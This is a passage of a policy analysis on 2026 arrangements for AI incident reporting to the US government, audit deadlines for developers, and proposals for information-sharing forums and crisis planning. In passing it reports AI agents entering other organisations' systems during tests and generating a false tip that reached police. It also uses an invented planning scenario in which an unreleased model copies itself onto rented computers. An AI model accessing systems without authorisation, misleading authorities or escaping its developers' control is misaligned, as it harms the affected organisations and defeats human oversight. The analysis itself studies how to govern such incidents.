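A developer might hesitate to confide in two of the Force's leaders. Michael wrote the Pentagon's justification for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. An official at Ferguson's agency, the FTC, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, so a company that reports an incident to the Force may be giving evidence to the people investigating it.

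Anthropic's call on 9 October was the Force's first known case. That day the Force issued a statement, reproduced by Curi and colleagues, telling all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm and prevent it from happening again. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it added. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) calls this a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies.

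The statement did not specify a penalty, a deadline in days, or which events counted as incidents. If a test model filled in a web form that it should have left alone, a cautious developer might report it, while another might consider it trivial. The Force justified its demand partly by citing the accord, which it called a memorandum of understanding, but the accord had created no duty to report incidents.

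The Force also expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Anthropic had not named the affected organisations in its report, at the request of some of them, according to The Business Times. An agency may have a good reason for such a request, such as still fixing the weakness, or it might simply be embarrassed. The State Department and the Philadelphia police chose to speak publicly, which settled whether to name them, but the Force did not explain what a company should do if a victim wants to stay anonymous.

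Clayton gave a fuller account on 17 October, on a programme hosted by Lara Trump, the president's daughter-in-law. According to MeriTalk, he said Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". He said developers are responsible even when their models act on their own. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites. He wanted the dialogue between companies and government to be "candid and comprehensive", so that officials would know about each step without holding developers back.

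Clayton also presented the visa forms as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting. But the Force had said eight days earlier that reporting was already "not optional". The October statement was most likely a demand backed by the government's general influence over the companies, and officials probably knew they would need a statute or regulation to make reporting a legal duty.

### The dates set on 3 December

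Members of the Force met representatives of the six signatories on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA (2026) lists the signatories as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The White House published the dates afterwards.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce how and when they will introduce internal controls |
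| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place; "aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These commitments are much easier to check than the accord itself because they require specific actions, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December. The board review is the exception, because the companies promised only to aim for it.

Companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor could start work without knowing what to measure the controls against. That may not matter if the auditors help to write the standards, but they would then be judging controls they had helped to design. The Force's report is due about a day after the board reviews, which leaves the Force little time to learn from them.

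According to *EUA* (2026), a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, the companies will coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. They and the White House stressed the need for standards for auditing internal safeguards. This arrangement gives the work to people who understand the systems, but it also lets the companies influence the rules their auditors will apply.

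The meeting also dealt with encryption. AI companies had recently made discoveries that affect the security of encryption methods now in use. Officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A joint public statement was useful because rumours of broken encryption could alarm banks and their customers. Given the government's record on encryption, outsiders have some reason to want to check the assessment, but they can't easily do so.

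Anthropic took part while apparently still excluded from Pentagon contracts, and its relations with the government were tense in other ways. In documents for its share sale, it warned investors that its public positions on AI could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Many risks that companies list in such documents never happen, and there is no evidence that the government had begun any such action. Still, this fear gives Anthropic a reason to be careful about what it tells officials.

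### Self-policing under an intelligence chief

One argument for the new arrangement is its speed. The Force made its first public demand five days after Trump announced it, and the companies accepted specific dates within about two months of the accord. A statute would probably have taken much longer.

There is also a good argument for having an intelligence chief in charge. When an unknown program starts probing a government website, officials need to find out quickly whether it belongs to a foreign intelligence service or to an American developer whose test has gone wrong. Clayton can ask both the intelligence agencies and the companies. Companies can also tell him secrets they would not want to put in a public filing, such as an unfixed weakness.

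This argument is weaker for the incidents that have happened. Philadelphia's police, the visa office and the Australian health scheme needed a prompt call from the developer more than secret intelligence. Foreign governments also have no obvious place in the arrangement. The October statement asked companies to cooperate with "federal and state law enforcement authorities", so it is unclear whether the Force would press a developer to call the Australian government.

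Candour is harder to judge. Anthropic reported cases that outsiders would probably never have discovered, which suggests that a company can be candid without being legally required to. But the Force responded by publicly calling the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. Anthropic explained the murder tip by saying that Claude had been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. Even if that is right, a plaintiff could quote the Force's description in court, so another developer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to say less.

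The missing penalties also matter for candour, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer 10 in bad publicity, legal fees and repairs, while hiding it costs 30 if somebody finds out. On cost alone, the developer will report only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above one in three. A fine of 70 for concealment would raise the cost of discovery to 100 and lower that threshold to one in ten. Legal protection that cut the cost of reporting from 10 to 3 would also lower the threshold to one in ten.

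The Force has announced neither. Harsh public statements discourage developers from reporting incidents. The information-sharing act that protects companies when they pass on cyber threat data may not cover a developer's report that its own product did the damage.

The arrangement has some enforcement behind it, although critics say it has none. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, so a signatory that falsely claimed to be following the accord might have to answer to Ferguson. The June memorandum also lets agencies end contracts with companies whose conduct conflicts with its policies. These powers are strong but vague, so a company cannot tell whether reporting an incident three weeks late would lead to a phone call, an investigation or the loss of its government business. The outcome might depend on its relations with the White House.

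The criticism about public scrutiny is harder to answer. The White House published the accord and the December dates, an improvement on the August testing framework. But under the accord the auditors report to the companies' directors, and neither the public nor the Force has an agreed right to see their findings. If an auditor discovered in March that a company's monitoring had missed a thousand test runs, the company could fix the problem privately, and nobody outside would know how common such failures were.

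Some secrecy would still be reasonable, because a detailed audit could help attackers. But companies could publish the number of incidents, when they discovered each one and when they told the victims without revealing any weakness. In Philadelphia, those dates were enough to show that Anthropic took much longer to find the false tip than to report it.

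## Conditions for trust, and proposals for a permanent forum

In 2026 developers and officials mostly worked out how to handle an emergency while it was happening. Several authors have proposed permanent arrangements instead. They assume that people respond better to an emergency when they already know each other and have agreed how to exchange information. That seems plausible but is hard to test, because large emergencies are rare and differ in many ways.

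### Do earlier relationships help?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, compares three past crises using published accounts and interviews. It concludes that crisis responses work best when they can draw on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 is their best example. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to lend to banks and guarantee their debts. Governments then reformed global finance largely by strengthening existing bodies, such as the G20.

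Their second case is the WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017, which infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to unlock their files. In Britain, where it disrupted over a third of National Health Service trusts, private companies led the first response alongside the recently opened National Cyber Security Centre. They exchanged information through informal contacts, which Wilkinson and colleagues think may have sped up the response. But some trusts shut down their own systems because nobody had advised them early enough, and the attack stopped spreading only when an independent researcher bought a web address. Many organisations had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier, and doing so would have helped them more than better contacts.

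The third case, COVID-19, shows that having an institution in place may not be enough. The World Health Organization had been preparing for pandemics for years, but it could not enforce anything, and governments disagreed about where the disease came from and whom to blame.

Three cases are too few to separate the effect of earlier relationships from other factors. The financial crisis also hit all the major economies at once, which gave them a common interest, and experts broadly agreed on how it was spreading. Wilkinson and colleagues had no comparable crisis in which the officials and bankers were strangers.

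The evidence from Salt Typhoon, the intrusion into US telecommunications networks, is also mixed. Just Security's article presents it as a failure to combine what government and carriers knew. But Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes a successful response, in which companies and the FBI contained the intruders in the United States and shared information with 80 other countries. Both accounts could be right if government and companies were slow to notice the intrusion but then worked well together. The law firm credits the 2015 information-sharing act (CISA 2015) with strengthening the response, though it advises companies on such laws and has some reason to praise them.

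People who work in AI security want more sharing. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, after a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. They ranked it sixth for cost-effectiveness, below incident response playbooks, which came third.

### What companies need from the law

Before a company tells the government about a problem, its lawyers will ask how the disclosure could hurt the company. Just Security's article and Rebecca Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) together raise six legal problems. Hersman used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction.

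The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires bodies that advise the government to announce their meetings, admit the public, keep public records and balance their membership. But a telecoms company that described an unfixed weakness at a public meeting would also reveal it to attackers. A proposal in Just Security would have Congress grant an exemption, while keeping some sessions public.

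Competitors who exchange information risk accusations of collusion under antitrust law, and AI companies already face lawsuits of this kind. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and are now rewriting it. Hersman cites a 2014 policy statement by the same agencies as a precedent for allowing well-designed information sharing. She also suggests that companies send anonymised data to a central body instead of to each other. For example, if three developers each reported attempts to copy their models, analysts could warn all three that such attempts were increasing without revealing anything about any company's customers or safeguards.

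**Liability.** Just Security proposes protecting developers from liability for reporting a problem, but not for the problem itself. Its model is a Federal Aviation Administration scheme that gives limited protection to airline employees who voluntarily report safety problems, with exceptions for crimes and deliberate misconduct. If a developer reported that it had leaked customers' data, nobody could sue it for making the report, but customers could still sue over the leak. This is fairer to victims than complete immunity, but it gives developers less reason to come forward, because customers may learn of the leak from the report.

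**Punishment.** Hersman wants firewalls to stop officials from using shared threat data in punitive regulatory or law enforcement action. Such a rule is hard to apply once an official has seen the data. Suppose a developer reports that its agent entered a hospital's network, and a month later a regulator opens an inquiry and says a news story prompted it. The developer would find this hard to disprove, so the rule should probably require the regulator to show where its evidence came from. The people who receive reports should also be separate from those who investigate companies. They are not separate in the Super Intelligence Force, because the FTC's chairman helps lead it.

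**Security clearances.** Hersman expects the number of cleared company staff to stay small, because vetting is slow and limited to US citizens. She suggests a permanent core of cleared experts, with others given access to a single secret when they need it. Agencies would also write "tear line" versions of their reports, which leave out the most sensitive details so that more people can read them. A developer might learn which kind of request to block without learning which foreign laboratory was making such requests.

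If a developer's tests show that a model can help someone build a weapon, export controls may apply to the results. Sending them to the wrong person could bring civil penalties or a criminal charge, so the company's safest choice is to tell nobody. Hersman thinks that Congress may have to change the law, but that a formal body could help in the meantime by clarifying who may receive such findings.

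The 2015 act already meets several of these conditions for cyber threats. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists its protections. Companies get an antitrust exemption for sharing threat information and protection from liability for monitoring their own systems. The information they share is exempt from public-records laws and keeps its trade-secret status, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes. But the act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". A developer that noticed a user trying to design a pathogen would probably need some other law to protect it.

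### What makes a channel last

Just Security argues that companies will not invest in a forum unless they expect it to outlast the administration that created it. It cites as evidence three bodies that existed when Trump returned to office in 2025.

| Body | Legal basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major cyber incidents | Executive order | Ended in early 2025 |
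| Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council | Discretionary exemption from the 1972 act | Ended in March 2025 |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Annual defence act for 2021 | Survived |

Legal basis is a better explanation for the difference than usefulness, because industry had widely praised the advisory council, according to CyberScoop. But the collaborative was also the only one of the three that planned operations, so an administration that wanted fewer advisory committees might have kept it whatever its legal basis.

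The advisory council's replacement has no firmer foundation. The Department of Homeland Security created it in July 2026 as the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. It has four kinds of council, for single sectors, groups of sectors, industries and regions. It will run for two years unless the department's secretary extends it, as Edwards (2026) reports in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure* reports the government's promise that more companies will take part than before. That may happen, but the department will still choose them.

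A statute can be unreliable too. The 2015 act lapsed twice before Congress restored it retroactively. Companies that shared information without protection in October 2025 received protection four months later, but they could not have counted on that when they shared it.

Even so, the first lapse seems to have had little effect on how much companies shared, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Perhaps they relied on established contacts or expected Congress to restore the protection. The lapse lasted only six weeks, so it can't show what companies would do if the protection ended for good.

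As of 23 November 2026, the act was due to expire on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The House has passed an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill, with the support of 35 business associations. But the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, because a motion to start failed in July amid arguments about Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain now that Democrats are about to take control of both chambers.

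Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, has separately held up a long renewal because he wants it to address his free speech concerns. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) also quotes industry associations as saying that Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new AI clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, depends on the act's protections. If they are right, the dispute with Paul could disrupt a programme that Trump ordered only in June.

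A statute makes it harder for a president to close a channel, but if the statute has an expiry date, any senator who can block its renewal gains leverage. Congress could leave out the date, although regular renewals make it reconsider a law that limits other people's right to sue.

### A forum chartered by Congress

Just Security's proposed forum would cover all of national security, including AI, telecommunications and critical minerals. A business leader elected by other companies and an official chosen by the president would co-chair it, and a small permanent staff would report to both. Congress and the members would share the cost, so that neither side's money dominated.

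The forum would hold public sessions on threats and enforcement priorities, and closed sessions under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Either chair could call an emergency session. Each year the board would publish an assessment of where coordination was failing, and the government's chair would have to respond to the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days. Members could run joint exercises, as electricity companies and banks already do.

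An obvious objection to the forum is that its discussions would achieve little. Just Security replies that a forum without binding powers is easier to get through Congress, and that officials would find its published findings difficult to ignore. The first point explains only how the forum might come to exist. The duty to reply within 90 days is more persuasive, because a company currently has no right to any answer. But that deadline suits policy questions better than emergencies, since Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled the whole dispute over Fable 5 in 18 days.

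If the industry chair had called an emergency session on the evening of 12 June, officials and Anthropic might have been able to compare evidence before the company had to switch off its models for everyone. However, the forum could not have compelled the Commerce Department to explain its order.

Large companies might also dominate the forum. Just Security's article makes a similar complaint about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic chose who could use Mythos to look for software flaws. The project found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but the public had to rely on one company's judgment about whom to include. Under the forum's published criteria, the board would select firms whose failure would spread to other sectors, rather than the biggest or best connected. It would reserve seats for start-ups and medium-sized companies, and give less weight to government contractors, which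 already have access to officials.

These rules would help include smaller companies, but a seat is less useful to a company that can't spare anyone to fill it. A large developer could send a full-time team to meetings and exercises, while a start-up might have to send its chief engineer. Large firms can also organise without the government. According to T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*, nearly 50 companies in six sectors have joined an expanded Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose members include several of the biggest American electricity companies. Reserved seats in a public forum would do more for a small water company than for one of these large utilities.

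Just Security argues that when the government simply calls business leaders as needed, which some of them will say it already does, it favours executives whom officials happen to know. The elected industry chair could reproduce this problem if large firms controlled the vote, and the proposal does not explain how votes would be counted.

### A centre for classified threats

Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center would be narrower and more secret. She calls the government's handling of Mythos and Fable a "pickup game" because both sides made up the rules as they went. She expects the next such crisis to involve biology. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so companies and governments are practiced at sharing information about them. Biological attacks are very rare, much of the intelligence about them is highly classified, and there is no established channel for discussing them with AI developers.

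Developers would send the centre suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, and findings about what their models can do, but not proprietary information or logs that identified users. Government analysts would compare these reports with secret intelligence and return warnings that developers could use to improve their safeguards. The centre would also run classified tests of models. Hersman suggests the National Counterterrorism Center as a guide, because it has secure facilities and codified rules for handling information about Americans.

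Suppose a developer notices several accounts asking related questions about making a virus more transmissible, none of them alarming on its own. The developer sends the pattern to the centre, where an analyst recognises it from intelligence about a foreign weapons programme. The analyst can't reveal the source but can warn every developer to look for the same sequence of questions, a warning that neither the company nor the agency could have produced alone.

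In the example, investigators would at some point want to know who owned the accounts, but Hersman wants to keep both identifying logs and domestic law enforcement out of the centre. Her ban on using shared data for punishment makes sense as protection for the company that reports, but it shouldn't protect someone building a weapon. The rules would need to distinguish between the two, perhaps by requiring the FBI to get the user's identity from the company through an ordinary court order.

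Companies would help govern the centre and contribute staff and money. Hersman thinks this would ensure information flowed in both directions. But the centre would also test those companies' models, so its testers might hesitate to report a result that embarrassed one of the companies. The companies could help set the rules for sharing information but have no say over the tests.

Secrecy is harder to avoid in the centre than in the chartered forum, since classified intelligence is the reason for having the centre. Congress could review the centre's work in private, but outsiders would have little way to tell whether it was useful. Smaller developers might also struggle to get staff cleared, although they could still receive the tear-line reports.

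Hersman hoped that agencies would set up the centre while forming the security partnerships that Trump ordered in June 2026. She urged them to start with practical, imperfect measures. But she wanted nondisclosure and antitrust agreements in place before the centre opened, and accepted that some protections might need new laws. The centre could open sooner on the president's authority alone, but the next president could then close it.

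### Channels for an international crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues consider what countries could agree on after an AI disaster. They think competition between the United States and China makes binding rules almost impossible now, but that a severe crisis might briefly change this, so governments should have agreements ready. They cite a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. American officials had drafted the plan years before countries agreed to it in 2016.

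Under these proposals, companies would have trusted emergency channels with national governments and through industry bodies. Governments would give their AI safety institutes a formal role in crises and agree on "red lines" that would trigger a response if crossed. Shutdown procedures for models would also be ready. Officials in rival countries would have direct lines to each other, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington.

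This comes closer than the other proposals to setting an activation trigger, but somebody would still have to decide whether a developer or a state had crossed a line. Even with a rule against AI-designed biological weapons, which is easy to support in principle, the countries involved might argue for months after a suspicious outbreak about whether AI had played any part, as countries did about the origin of COVID-19.

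Wilkinson and colleagues accept that international meetings are too slow for an emergency, but reply that such meetings can establish a common vocabulary for officials to use in private calls. They also warn against leaving countries out, because poorer countries had little influence over the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis but had to live with them. Small AI companies could make the same complaint about rules that governments write with the largest developers.

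They also urge developers to close unnecessary information gaps, but only by sharing information that has no implications for national security or competition. This recommendation is easy to accept, but it excludes most of the information officials would need in a crisis. Hersman's centre would handle some of that information.

### Planning for what governments must be able to do

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a planning method rather than a new body. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those ranked highest. Britain ranked pandemic influenza first for years, and its plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. Since nobody can reliably predict AI emergencies, the paper recommends that governments identify the abilities they would need across many different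 emergencies.

The planners start with four kinds of threat: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they choose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each one. This is meant to stop them from choosing only the scenarios they already worry about. An earlier American exercise had 15 scenarios, of which 12 involved terrorism.

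The planners then list actions a government might have to take, such as containing an AI system already in use, and rate each one against every scenario. They ask whether the action would be relevant, whether a competent government could do it without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3.

Finally, they set priorities by different rules. This example uses invented scores and a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers.

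| | Mobilising government bodies | Containing the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 2 | 3 |
| Side effects | 1 | 2 |
| "No regret": effectiveness at least 2, side effects at most 2 | Passes | Passes |
| "Decisive only": effectiveness 3, side effects at most 2 | Fails | Passes |
| "Do no harm": effectiveness at least 2, side effects 1 | Passes | Fails |

A government that cared most about avoiding side effects would invest in the first ability, and one that wanted to stop the crisis outright would invest in the second. If an ability passes under most rules in most scenarios, officials can start preparing it before they agree on a rule.

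In the pilot, two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. But mobilising institutions passed the "decisive only" rule in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed system passed in 32 per cent. Coordination therefore seems useful in many emergencies but rarely enough to end one. Its high ranking partly reflects the method, since a general ability such as getting the right officials together will be relevant to more scenarios than a specialised one.

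The pilot is too small to support firm conclusions, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. They rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. Rating all 65 abilities once for each of the 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments, and a proper study would need several experts for each assessment. The method also has no criterion for when a government should act, so it can't supply the activation trigger that most of the other proposals lack.

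The pilot suggests that governments could handle parts of a biological or cyber emergency with existing institutions but are less ready for a loss of control. Hersman would start with biology because it has no channel for sharing secret information with developers. Both could be right, since a health ministry may know how to manage an outbreak but have no way to learn from a developer that one is coming. But the incidents of 2026, in which agents entered other organisations' systems during tests, are a reason not to leave loss of control until later.

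Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which networks of trust already exist between governments, developers and allied regulators. They cite Wilkinson and colleagues' Chatham House paper as finding that response networks formed during past crises rather than before them. That reading is questionable, because Wilkinson and colleagues emphasise that the financial crisis mainly empowered institutions that already existed. The recommendation is still sensible, because it takes little effort and officials would otherwise have to decide during the emergency who is in charge.

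### How the proposals fit together

| Proposal | What it would mainly provide | Legal basis | Power in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartered forum | Regular discussion between companies and officials | New statute | Either chair can call a meeting |
| Threat fusion centre | Exchange of classified threat information | Presidential authority at first, probably with new legal protections | Can send warnings |
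| Chatham House's channels | Emergency contacts and draft international agreements | Existing institutes and industry bodies with larger roles | Crossing a red line could activate agreed procedures |
| Capability planning | A list of what governments need to be able to do | Existing national planning systems | None |

The four proposals overlap less than they appear to. A government could adopt all of them, though the forum and the centre would both need the same senior officials' time. The planning exercise could come first, because it needs no new law and might show which of the other proposals would be most useful.

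None of these proposals would settle the terms on which a developer supplies its models in an emergency. The forum could give the two sides a place to negotiate, and the centre could tell them more about the threats they were preparing for. But a developer would still need a contract to know what it had to deliver and how much the government would pay.
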